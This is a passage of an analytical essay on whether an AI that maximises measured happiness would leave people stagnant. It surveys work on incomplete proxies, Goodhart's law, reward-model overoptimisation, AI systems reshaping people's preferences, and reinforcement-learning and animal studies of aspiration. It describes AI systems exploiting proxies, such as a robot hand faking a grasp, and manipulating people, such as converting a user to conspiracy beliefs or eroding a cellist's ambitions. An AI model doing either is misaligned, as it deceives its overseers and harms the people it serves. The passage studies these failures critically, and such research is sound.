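A system with such a conscience is not a happiness maximiser, because it gets no credit for making a good outcome better. But the conscience would not prevent stagnation, because a comfortable life with nothing to do would score well above any threshold meant to catch electrocution.

Later work extended these early experiments to other material. In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) collected pleasantness rankings for 26,670 videos and trained models to score the videos. They warned that their annotators might not represent a range of cultures and discouraged using the data in deployed systems.

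Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, asked four language models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts such as their income and health. The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple linear regression. The regression was trained on part of the same survey, though, and much stronger language models have come out since. All four models gave too little weight to how free people felt, and three gave too much to education. These biases may matter more than the size of the errors, because an AI that relied on such predictions would too readily trade people's freedom for other things.

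### When the score leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute requires reducing another. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving the world by that measure.

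Their first theorem applies to any continuous proxy that rises with every attribute it includes. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included one. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

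Suppose a person divides ten units of time and energy between comfort *c* and exploration *e*. Her true wellbeing is √*c* + √*e*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. She starts with one unit of comfort and nine of exploration.

| Comfort | Exploration | True wellbeing | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | Starting point |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | Best possible |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | Where an optimiser stops if it gives exploration half weight |
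| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | No better than the start |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | Where an optimiser stops if it counts only comfort |

An optimiser that counts only comfort helps her until *c* reaches 5, so anyone who checked on her before then would see an improvement. After that it harms her. Losing the last unit of exploration lowers her wellbeing by 0.84, more than losing the previous four units combined.

An optimiser that gives exploration half weight maximises √*c* + ½√*e*. It stops adding comfort when another unit would raise its score no more than a unit of exploration would, which happens when *c* is four times *e*. The person ends up only 0.23 below the best possible result, and with any weight above a third she is still better off than when she started. So a measure that undervalues exploration can do much less damage than one that omits it.

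Small errors in a proxy can still sometimes have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can earn a large reward M by reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also rewards a stepping stone to the goal, the agent can average M/20 by staying there, which is more than it would get by going on, so it never reaches the goal. Similarly, a cellist rests partly so that she can practise well the next day, but a machine that treated her rest as even slightly valuable in itself might keep her resting.

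Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes wellbeing below any given level. The first is that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of wellbeing *u*, the set of possible states at least as good as *u* must be compact (closed and bounded). The second is that some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

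The loss in the comfort example is limited because exploration can't fall below zero. This is probably a better model of stagnation, since real people face the same limit. The loss also depends on diminishing returns. If wellbeing were *c* + *e*, it would be 10 however she divided her time, and ignoring exploration would do no harm.

The theorems also assume that comfort and exploration compete. A person who sleeps well and worries less about money may explore more, in which case an optimiser that counted only comfort would increase both, at least for a while. A hedonist could also reject the example's formula because it counts exploration as good in itself, an assumption the theorem can't justify because it only shows what happens to goods that are omitted.

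Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute as it is. In the example, this would prevent any harm but also any benefit, because all ten units are already in use and comfort could not rise without taking units from exploration. This remedy would help only if the robot could find new resources.

The other is for the human to keep changing the proxy. At the start, a little more comfort is worth three times as much to her as a little more exploration, so she tells the robot to increase comfort. She checks regularly and stops it when the two are worth the same, at *c* = 5. This is guaranteed to help if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks. She also has to keep caring about exploration, because if the robot made her lose interest in it, she would see no reason to stop the robot.

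### When the system raises the measurement

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996. It also uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's division of the law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each could affect an AI that maximises the life satisfaction people report in surveys.

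Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose average satisfaction is 5, and passing moods cause as much of the variation in people's reports as real differences in their lives do. Someone who reports 9 then has an expected true satisfaction of 7. An AI that selects for high reports will get less true satisfaction than the reports indicate, but higher reports still mean better lives on average.

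In extremal Goodhart, a relationship between the measure and the goal that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. People who laugh more may be happier within the normal range, but someone who laughs all day because of a drug may not be. Causal Goodhart arises when the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. Concertgoers might report more satisfaction because they are healthy enough to go out, so sending tickets to people in hospital would not have the same effect. Adversarial Goodhart requires a system that deliberately manipulates the measure, for example by pressing people to answer 10 on a satisfaction survey.

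Gao and colleagues measured how far an AI can optimise a proxy before the true result suffers. Their proxy was a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they will prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and these models work much like the wellbeing function W. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

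One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one the proxy rates highest. Another is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that it gets higher scores. To measure how far either method had moved the model from its original behaviour, the researchers used *d*, the square root of a standard statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. These curves fitted the gold score R:

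best of *n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At *d* = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the whole gain has disappeared. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for *n* up to 60,000.

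Regressional Goodhart alone would slow the improvement without reversing it, so Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. They considered their GPT-3-based systems too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar behaviour in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Quality still declined after correcting for the length of answers, although writing longer answers is an obvious way to exploit a judge that favours them.

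Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more preference data would help. They proved that under simplified conditions the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model. Once K exceeds log M, pushing harder brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation, so developers should increase K only as fast as the logarithm of the data. In their experiments, they raised M from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase raises √log M by only 40%.

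The formula fitted the results closely, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better in one set of tests with noisy labels. The experiments are therefore better evidence that more data helps slowly than that the exact formula is right. For a happiness maximiser, this means asking people more questions of the same kind would make its score safer to maximise, but much more slowly than one might hope.

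In these experiments an AI model serves as the final judge, so they leave out the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) points to a related problem with advice. Current training mostly counts an answer as successful if the user endorses it immediately, so a user's regret a month later doesn't affect the score.

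A system can also learn directly from a score for feelings. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to improve the mood of simulated users. Each simulated user was a language model with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, and it updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The final score was the reward. Training raised the model's average on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations in which the user's final score was below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

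Wang and colleagues observed that the model moved from offering solutions towards showing empathy. This fits premise 2, since sympathy can raise a mood score within ten exchanges, while the benefits of solving a problem usually come later. But the model's instructions were to make its friend feel better, and some versions of it improved more at practical suggestions. A real person might also feel comforted and then solve the problem herself. The same kind of simulator trained and graded the model, so the experiment can't show whether a real person would feel better, let alone whether they would do less afterwards.

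### When the system changes the person

Suppose satisfaction is a person's attainment divided by her aspiration level, the standard she judges herself against. A cellist who plays at level 6 and wants to play at level 10 has a satisfaction of 6/10. A teacher could raise it to 10/10 by improving her playing. A machine could reach the same score by lowering her aspiration to 6, which gives 6/6. She is satisfied in both cases, so the measurement is accurate.

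Which method is more efficient depends on her current levels of playing and aspiration. At the start, raising her playing by one level gives 7/10, or 0.70, while lowering her aspiration by one level gives 6/9, or 0.67. If both took the same effort, the machine would begin by teaching her. But lowering her aspiration has increasing returns. At 6/3 her satisfaction is 2, and lowering her aspiration by one more level raises it to 3, while raising her playing by one level raises it only to 2.33. With no upper limit on the score, the machine would eventually do best by reducing her aspiration towards zero. If the score can't go above 1, the machine gains nothing by lowering her aspiration below 6, but it may still lower it to 6 instead of giving her years of lessons.

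*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this problem. In standard models of decision-making, a person's preferences stay fixed. The paper's model adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, and lets the AI's actions change it. The same person can then score the same event differently at different times.

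In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every later showing +100. The total over three rounds is 100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two rounds ahead, although he did not want this at the start.

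They prove a general version for a simple world with two possible states of mind, in which the person cannot go back after changing from one to the other. If the best possible long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Suppose the cellist's satisfaction is 0.6 a day, and an AI could spend ten days talking her out of her ambitions. She would be upset during those days, so her satisfaction would fall to 0.2, but it would then rise to 1 permanently. The AI would make up the loss in another ten days. If lessons would also bring her to 1 but take five years, the AI would talk her out of her ambitions because that is quicker.

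Making the AI plan only a short way ahead would rule out some kinds of influence, because their benefits would come too late to affect its choices. But Carroll and colleagues point out that other kinds have immediate benefits. Clickbait gets attention today but makes users trust the system less later, so an AI that considered only today would keep using it.

They also compare eight possible objectives for an AI that can change what people want. The objectives differ in whose judgement counts, and each has weaknesses.

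| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections to the change don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old wants or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | It gives up on helping people develop better wants, and some bad influence remains |
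| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how their wants develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable choice |

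ParetoUD would protect the cellist, because it allows a plan only if every possible version of her rates it at least as highly as inaction, and the current version would reject losing her ambition. But the rule would also forbid a therapist from treating a perfectionist who currently wants to stay one. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story in Bob's case, while keeping the mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable. The model can therefore identify when an AI has a reason to change people, but it can't distinguish manipulation from education. Making that distinction requires a view about which adaptive preferences are acceptable.

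These results support premise 2 for a machine that can easily change people's wants, plans far ahead and measures satisfaction by the wants people have at the time. They give much less support if changing wants is difficult, or if the machine has to satisfy the wants people had before it intervened. The initial-reward objective can lead to the opposite mistake of serving wants that people no longer have. In an example adapted from Parfit, an AI pushes a man, Derek, to become a poet because that was his greatest ambition, and keeps him at it even though he now hates the life.

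### How hard the machine should try

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider how these dangers grow with ability. In their example, a humanoid robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal may rearrange the world into something nobody would want. They attribute the danger to great competence at pursuing the wrong objective. They acknowledge that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been harmless, and that designers can usually correct each one after finding it.

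Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about human preferences a fixed objective must contain if a very capable AI is to pursue it safely:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest chance that the AI could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how much better the result has to be than the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. Suppose an arbitrary goal yields 0.01 on a scale where safety requires 0.5, and the AI has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any particular outcome. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing one acceptable future might take terabytes, and that the AI might need millions or billions of such descriptions because most would turn out to be unattainable.

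The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. People's values don't fit this assumption, since someone who would like one quiet garden would probably like a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the minimum stays very large, but they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. The theorem covers only objectives based on outcomes. It would not apply directly if a designer rewarded a machine for imitating good teachers or forbade it to touch anyone's brain, because the designer would then be judging the machine's actions.

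Even where the theorem applies, it predicts only that the result will be bad, not that people will be idle and contented. An AI with a poor measure of happiness might instead produce something like Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces. General results about proxies therefore support premise 2 less than the models of changing wants do.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others, there is always some proxy, however little information it contains, that improves on the starting point when optimised to some limited extent. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping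 early.

The law guarantees that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but gives no method for finding it. In the comfort example, wellbeing peaks at *c* = 5, while the comfort score keeps rising smoothly until *c* = 10. A designer who could measure only comfort would see no sign at *c* = 5 that the machine should stop.

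## Simulations and evolutionary models of happiness and exploration

Premise 3 of the stagnation argument is that people without unmet wants stop striving and exploring. Economists and computer scientists have built models in which they can set how easily an individual becomes happy and then watch what it does. In many of these models, discontent is useful because it drives an individual away from places that have nothing to offer. But other things can also drive it away, and too much discontent is harmful.

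### Learning from reward

Most of the models use reinforcement learning, in which a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a square on a grid. It takes an action, such as moving left, and receives a reward, which is simply a number. For each action in each state it keeps an estimate, Q, of the reward that will follow in the long run, and it revises the estimate after every step:

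new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may settle for the first decent option it finds, so programmers usually make it act at random some of the time, which is the simplest form of exploration.

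### Happiness as a measuring instrument

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) treat happiness as an instrument for comparing possible actions and ask what kind of instrument evolution would favour. A draft of the article (Rayo and Becker, 2005) uses the example of a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She chooses where to look, and her happiness depends on how much she finds, which is partly a matter of luck. The model gives her brain two limits: her happiness must stay between 0 and 1, and she cannot tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by too little.

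In an invented example, a forager's best tree yields 10 fruits on average and the next best yields 9, both with a standard deviation of 2. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 fruits, she would expect 0.10 from the best tree and 0.09 from the other. If she couldn't notice differences smaller than 0.05, she would have no preference. But if her happiness jumped from 0 to 1 at 10 fruits, she would expect 0.50 from the best tree and 0.31 from the other, and could easily tell which was better. Rayo and Becker prove that such a jump is the best design when happiness has a limited range and small differences in it go unnoticed. The jump should be close to the average yield of her best option.

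Suppose a wet season adds 20 fruits to every tree. If the jump stayed at 10, either tree would make her completely happy and she could no longer choose between them, so the jump has to move to 30.

This implies hedonic adaptation, the return of happiness towards its earlier level after circumstances change. If conditions drift from day to day, yesterday's harvest is the best forecast of today's, so it becomes the reference point, and she is happy when she gathers more than she did yesterday. If good and bad luck are equally likely, she is happy on half of her days, in both lean and rich years. When more of the past helps to predict the present, the reference point becomes an average over a longer period and she adapts more slowly.

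Comparison with other people follows in the same way. If the weather affects everyone's harvest, the average harvest of her neighbours shows how good the weather was, and subtracting it gives a better measure of how well she chose. Where conditions also drift, her happiness depends on whether her harvest has grown more than theirs:

(her harvest today − hers yesterday) − (their average today − theirs yesterday)

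She therefore gets used to her neighbours' success as well as her own. A neighbour who has always been richer bothers her less than one who has just overtaken her.

If an AI held the gatherer's happiness at 1 however much fruit she gathered, all trees would seem equally good to her and she would choose among them at random. In the model, she would keep gathering fruit, but badly. The model can't show whether she would stop altogether, because it assumes that she always does something.

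Rayo and Becker show that a moving reference point would have helped our ancestors, but they do not show that evolution produced it for this reason. Their result also depends on the brain's limits. If the hunter-gatherer could perceive any difference in happiness, however small, her happiness could stay between 0.9 and 1 all her life and still guide her perfectly well. In principle, an AI could make people permanently happy without impairing their choices by sharpening their perception of small differences in pleasure.

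If happiness is a measuring instrument, maximising it may seem like a mistake. *Against maximizing happiness* compares changing people's emotions without advancing their goals to fighting global warming by tinkering with thermometers. A hedonist can reply that people care about how they feel for its own sake, which isn't true of thermometer readings. Pain evolved as an alarm, but it is still bad for the person feeling it when nothing is wrong.

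### Agents that are hard to please

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether discontent helps an agent learn. They placed agents on a grid of 49 squares, divided by walls. One square held food that gave 1 point per step, a few held poison that took away 1 point, and a few were sinkholes that were hard to leave. The other squares gave no points. An agent that reached the food could stay there for the rest of its 2,500 steps.

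The researchers scored every agent by the points it collected, but they varied the number it learned from:

*f* = w₁ × *r* + w₂ × (*r* − Q) + w₃ × (*r* − ρ)

The objective term, *r*, is the points themselves. The expectation term, *r* − Q, measures how far the points exceed what the agent had come to expect. The comparison term, *r* − ρ, measures how far they exceed an aspiration level, ρ, which the researchers chose. They tried 1,330 combinations of the three weights, with a range of aspiration levels, in 100 versions of the grid. They treated *f* as the agent's happiness at that moment, but acknowledged that it was a simple stand-in for human happiness.

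In another experiment the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps, and the agents had 5,000 steps. These are the average scores of the best agent of each kind:

| What the agent learned from | Fixed world | Changing world |
|---|---|---|
| Objective term only | 1,322 | 840 |
| Expectation term only | 1,447 | 1,483 |
| Comparison term only | 2,097 | 2,669 |
| Expectation and comparison | 2,067 | 2,846 |

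Dubey and colleagues explained the results with a corridor of four states that has food in the last one. All estimates start at 0. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 in the first state, so its estimate for that state falls below 0. The next state still has an estimate of 0, so the agent moves there, gets −0.95 again and moves on. At the food it gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, the only positive number in the corridor, and it stays. An agent that learns only from the points gets 0 in every empty state, so it has no reason to go forward instead of back and wanders until it finds the food by chance.

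The comparison term also helps an agent leave a place that used to be good. With γ at 0.99, the agent that learns only from points comes to value the food state at 100. When the food moves to the other end of the corridor, the agent gets 0 where it used to get 1, but its estimate falls so slowly that it still has not found the new location 50 steps later. The agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 values the food state at only 5 and gets −0.95 as soon as the food is gone. Adding the expectation term makes the drop larger, so the agent leaves even sooner.

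An aspiration level can also be too low. An agent with a level of −0.1 gets +0.1 in every empty state, so, like Martin in his garden, it is pleased wherever it goes and will most likely never find the food. Ignoring the weight w₃, which affects only the scale, 2,500 steps in empty states would give this agent a lifetime total of 250. The best agent in the fixed world, which had an aspiration level of 0.9, collected 2,097 points, but subtracting 0.9 at each of 2,500 steps leaves −153. A machine that maximised *f* and could set the aspiration level would therefore choose the agent that never eats, unless it could also lead an agent with a low level to the food.

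Very high aspirations harmed performance too. On a larger grid, where the agent returned to the start after each meal, the comparison term made the starting squares look worse with every visit. Because eating led back to them, one agent began to avoid the food, taking three steps to reach a square one step away. Adding the expectation term prevented this, since an agent that expects something bad and gets a reward of 0 has done better than it expected. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through the agent's life also worked.

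In further tests, the agents chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain payoffs. When the options were nearly equal, an aspiration level lowered *f* without improving the score. When the payoffs drifted constantly, the agent that collected the most had an aspiration level that rose at every step, from 1.5 to about 26 over its lifetime, and its happiness kept falling. Dubey and colleagues conclude that agents with the highest scores tend to be moderately unhappy. Their conclusion is fair for agents with a comparison term, but agents that learn only from points are happiest when they score best.

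### Why a constant can change exploration

An aspiration level lowers every reward by the same amount, and this never changes which course of action is best. With γ at 0.99, taking away 0.95 at each step lowers the long-run value of any course of action by 95. Staying at the food falls from 100 to 5 and staying in an empty state falls from 0 to −95, so the food is still better by 100. In general, adding a constant *d* to every reward adds *d*/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, or rule for choosing actions, and their order stays the same. (An agent that could end the task early would be an exception, because it might do best to quit if every reward were negative.)

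But the agents in these experiments start with an estimate of 0 for everything, not with the true values. If the true value of an empty state is −95, an estimate of 0 is far too optimistic, and every state the agent visits soon looks worse than those it has not tried. If the researchers instead add 0.1 to every reward, the true value of staying in an empty state is 10. The estimate of 0 is then too low, so the first state the agent tries soon looks better than the rest. The agent stays there, although the food would be worth 110.

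Exploration therefore depends on whether the unknown looks better than the known. An agent could receive a high reward everywhere and still explore if it began by expecting even more from places it had not tried. Dubey and colleagues compared aspiration levels with optimistic starting estimates and concluded that one cannot be reduced to the other. In their basic learning rule, however, subtracting a fixed 0.95 from each reward produces exactly the same choices as leaving the rewards unchanged and starting every estimate at 95. The two methods differ only when the aspiration level changes or the rule includes the expectation term.

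One of their comparison programs explores without any aspiration level. It chooses among the ten options by adding a bonus to each estimate:

estimate + √(2 log *t* / N)

Here *t* is the number of choices so far and *N* is the number of times the program has tried that option, so rarely tried options get a larger bonus. In a stable world with clearly different options, this program scored 4,876. The best agent with a changing aspiration level scored 4,796, and an agent with neither scored 4,384. The agents with aspiration levels did better after the researchers suddenly shuffled the payoffs, a change the standard bonus formula is not designed to handle.

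These results count against premise 3 as a general rule. Contentment stops an agent from exploring if it expects untried options to be no better than what it has. Martin may be like that, but a cellist can enjoy every piece she plays and still expect to enjoy the next one more.

### Happiness as the gap between outcome and expectation

Because a constant makes no real difference to the task, Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that it should not make an agent happier either. They equate reward with pleasure and define happiness as the gap between how things turn out and how the agent expected them to turn out:

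happiness = *r* + γ × V(next) − V(now)

V is the agent's estimate of all future reward from a given point. The gap combines an immediate surprise, which they call payout, with a change in prospects, which they call good news. In their example, Mary is flying on a budget airline and gets a free drink just as she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small payout and the announcement is terrible news, so she is unhappy overall. If she had already expected a crash, the announcement would hardly change her prospects, and she would be glad of the drink.

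Their worked example has two states, which can stand for home and abroad. Staying at home gives a reward of 0, going abroad gives −1, and staying abroad gives 2 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying abroad is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4, and leaving home is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the agent should go. An agent that starts with a slightly negative estimate of the value of leaving never goes, so its happiness stays at 0.

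Suppose another agent starts with an estimate of 0.1 for leaving home and 0.1 for staying abroad. Its happiness is −1 + 0.05 − 0.1 = −1.05 on the way and 2 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 1.95 on its first step abroad. If α is 0.1, its happiness then falls by 5% at each step, halving about every 14 steps, because its estimate rises towards 4 while its reward stays at 2. Daswani and Leike take the example as some evidence that pessimism does not produce the happiest agents, since this optimistic agent has one bad step followed by many good ones.

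They also prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. If V is correct, V(now) is by definition the average of *r* + γ × V(next), so the gap between them averages zero. The agent can still have good and bad luck, but they cancel out. If nothing in the world is random, the agent's happiness is zero at every step.

On this definition, a static world cannot keep anyone happy. Martin may go on enjoying his garden, but once he knows what each day will bring, his happiness averages zero. A hedonist like Bentham would count Martin's pleasure and ignore whether it exceeded his expectations. The agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 is happy all its life by Dubey and colleagues' measure, but by Daswani and Leike's it is happy only until it has learned to expect 0.1 a step. Zero happiness does not imply apathy. The agent abroad still chooses the best action available,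 and it no longer explores because it has nothing left to find out.

A machine that maximised this kind of happiness would have to keep exceeding people's expectations. It could keep improving the world, but people who came to expect the improvement would stop being surprised by it. It could also stop them from learning, so that their expectations stayed low. If the agent at home had an estimate of −3 for everything and never revised it, staying put would give it a happiness of 0 − 1.5 + 3 = 1.5 at every step. Daswani and Leike point out that such an agent would take no sensible actions. People in this state would be constantly relieved that things were no worse and would never find out what else they could do.

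### Gradients of bliss

David Pearce thinks people can be extremely happy and still strive. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995), he proposed using genetic engineering to abolish suffering and replace pain with "gradients of bliss", differences between greater and lesser degrees of pleasure. On his view, motivation needs one option to feel better than another, but neither has to feel bad. In an interview, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (Raal, 2025), he illustrated this with numbers. If human feelings now range from −10 to +10, engineers could shift the range to +70 to +100. An injury that would once have hurt might then lower someone's mood from 95 to 72.

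The algebra of rewards partly supports Pearce. Multiplying every reward by 1.5 and adding 85 turns −10 into 70 and +10 into 100. Neither multiplying by a positive number nor adding a constant changes the best policy, so everything worth doing before the change would still be worth doing. But a learner with unchanged expectations would find the first thing it tried far better than expected and might try nothing else. Pearce's engineers would therefore have to raise people's expectations of unfamiliar things as well as their happiness.

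The size of the range matters too. In Pearce's example, it grows from 20 units to 30. If engineers could raise only the bottom, say to a range from +5 to +10, all differences would shrink to a quarter of their size. By Rayo and Becker's reasoning, people would then make worse choices unless they also became more sensitive to small differences.

Pearce accepts that uniform euphoria would not motivate anyone to act, learn or raise children, so he agrees with premise 3 about that kind of happiness. He expects his gradients to do better, partly because raising dopamine activity in the brain can strengthen motivation and widen the range of things people find rewarding. The algebra cannot test this biological claim. He also admits that humanity might get stuck in a state that was good but well short of the best, though he thinks his approach makes this less likely.

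A machine designed only to maximise the happiness score would have little reason to keep Pearce's gradients, because everyone staying at 100 scores higher than everyone moving between 70 and 100. It would keep the dips only if people needed them to stay alive and well, and Pearce observes that people served by robots might not need to look after themselves. His proposal shows that happiness and striving are compatible, but a designer would have to aim for both.

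### How far the agents resemble people

Dubey and colleagues deliberately chose severely limited agents, which build no model of the world and learn only from their own experience. A person can hear about a better place from someone else and go there without first becoming miserable where she is. The agents also do not get bored, have no companions to compare themselves with and cannot control their own aspirations. The researchers warn against generalising from such simple worlds.

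In these worlds there was always something better to find. The best aspiration level varied with how easy it was to reach, from 0.9 where an agent could stay at the food to 0.001 on the large grid. If a capable AI had already brought people the best of everything, they would gain less from exploring, and high aspirations might only make them unhappy. Contentment would then be a sensible response to the world the AI had made, but it would not restore whatever people lost by no longer exploring.

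Daswani and Leike tested their definition of happiness on data from a smartphone game in which thousands of people chose between certain rewards and gambles and rated their happiness as they played. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up recent rewards. They call the result inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the two models made similar predictions.

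In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, a single number determines both how happy the agent is and what it learns to pursue. The brain may keep these separate, and the researchers acknowledge that psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. If the two can vary separately in people, an AI could raise people's enjoyment and leave their ambition intact, or remove their ambition without adding any enjoyment.

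## Studies of pleasure, contentment and effort in animals and people

Happiness and motivation seem to be partly separate in animal brains, unlike in Dubey and colleagues' simulated agents. This complicates premise 3, the claim that people without unmet wants stop striving and exploring. Researchers have studied pleasure and effort in rats with electrodes in their brains, in a handful of patients with implants, and in thousands of people in everyday life. The electrodes had dramatic effects on a few subjects. In the larger studies, people's happiness stayed within the usual range.

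### Rats at a lever

The psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the part of an open field where it had last received a brief electric current in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he went home and announced that he had made a real discovery, one that would still hold up the next day. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that current in certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward.

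*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes experiments in which rats could stimulate their own brains. Each rat was in a small box with a pedal, and every press sent a current to an electrode in its brain for up to half a second. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode in the most effective places, rats pressed as often as 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then continued at the same rate.

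These animals worked for the stimulation. Olds had some of them run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day but only 12 on the fourth, so they were learning the route and remembering it overnight. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to reach the lever than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would tolerate to reach food.

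The effect also depended on the position of the electrode. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, kept pressing until they were physically exhausted. A rat with an electrode farther forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24, so it seems to have had enough. Popular accounts of rats that cannot stop usually leave out rats with septal electrodes.

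In 1965 two groups of researchers found that some hungry rats would choose electrical stimulation of the brain over food. *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965) reported one of these findings. Researchers disagreed about the reason. The current might have produced the same signal as eating, or upset the rats' body temperature and blood sugar, or the rats might still have been hungry and simply preferred the current.

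Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, found a way to tell these explanations apart. They kept 16 rats without water for 23½ hours a day, then gave each of them half an hour in a box with two levers, one for water and one for brain stimulation. Over four days of testing, eight rats almost entirely neglected the water and the other eight went on drinking. When the researchers repeated the test with food, the same eight rats neglected it. The researchers then played back to each rat the pattern of stimulation it had given itself, while only the lever for water or food worked. This stimulation did not reduce the rats' efforts to get water or food. The rats that had neglected food pressed for it more than they had just before the playback began, perhaps because they were still regaining lost weight.

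This result casts some doubt on premise 3. A happiness-maximising AI would presumably give people pleasure without making them press a lever for it. Rossi and Stutz did the same for rats in the last part of their experiment, and the rats kept working for what they needed. They neglected themselves only when stimulation and food competed for their time. But the free stimulation had not made the rats less hungry. The experiment suggests that pleasure, if that is what the rats felt, leaves other wants in place, and it doesn't show how an animal would behave without those wants.

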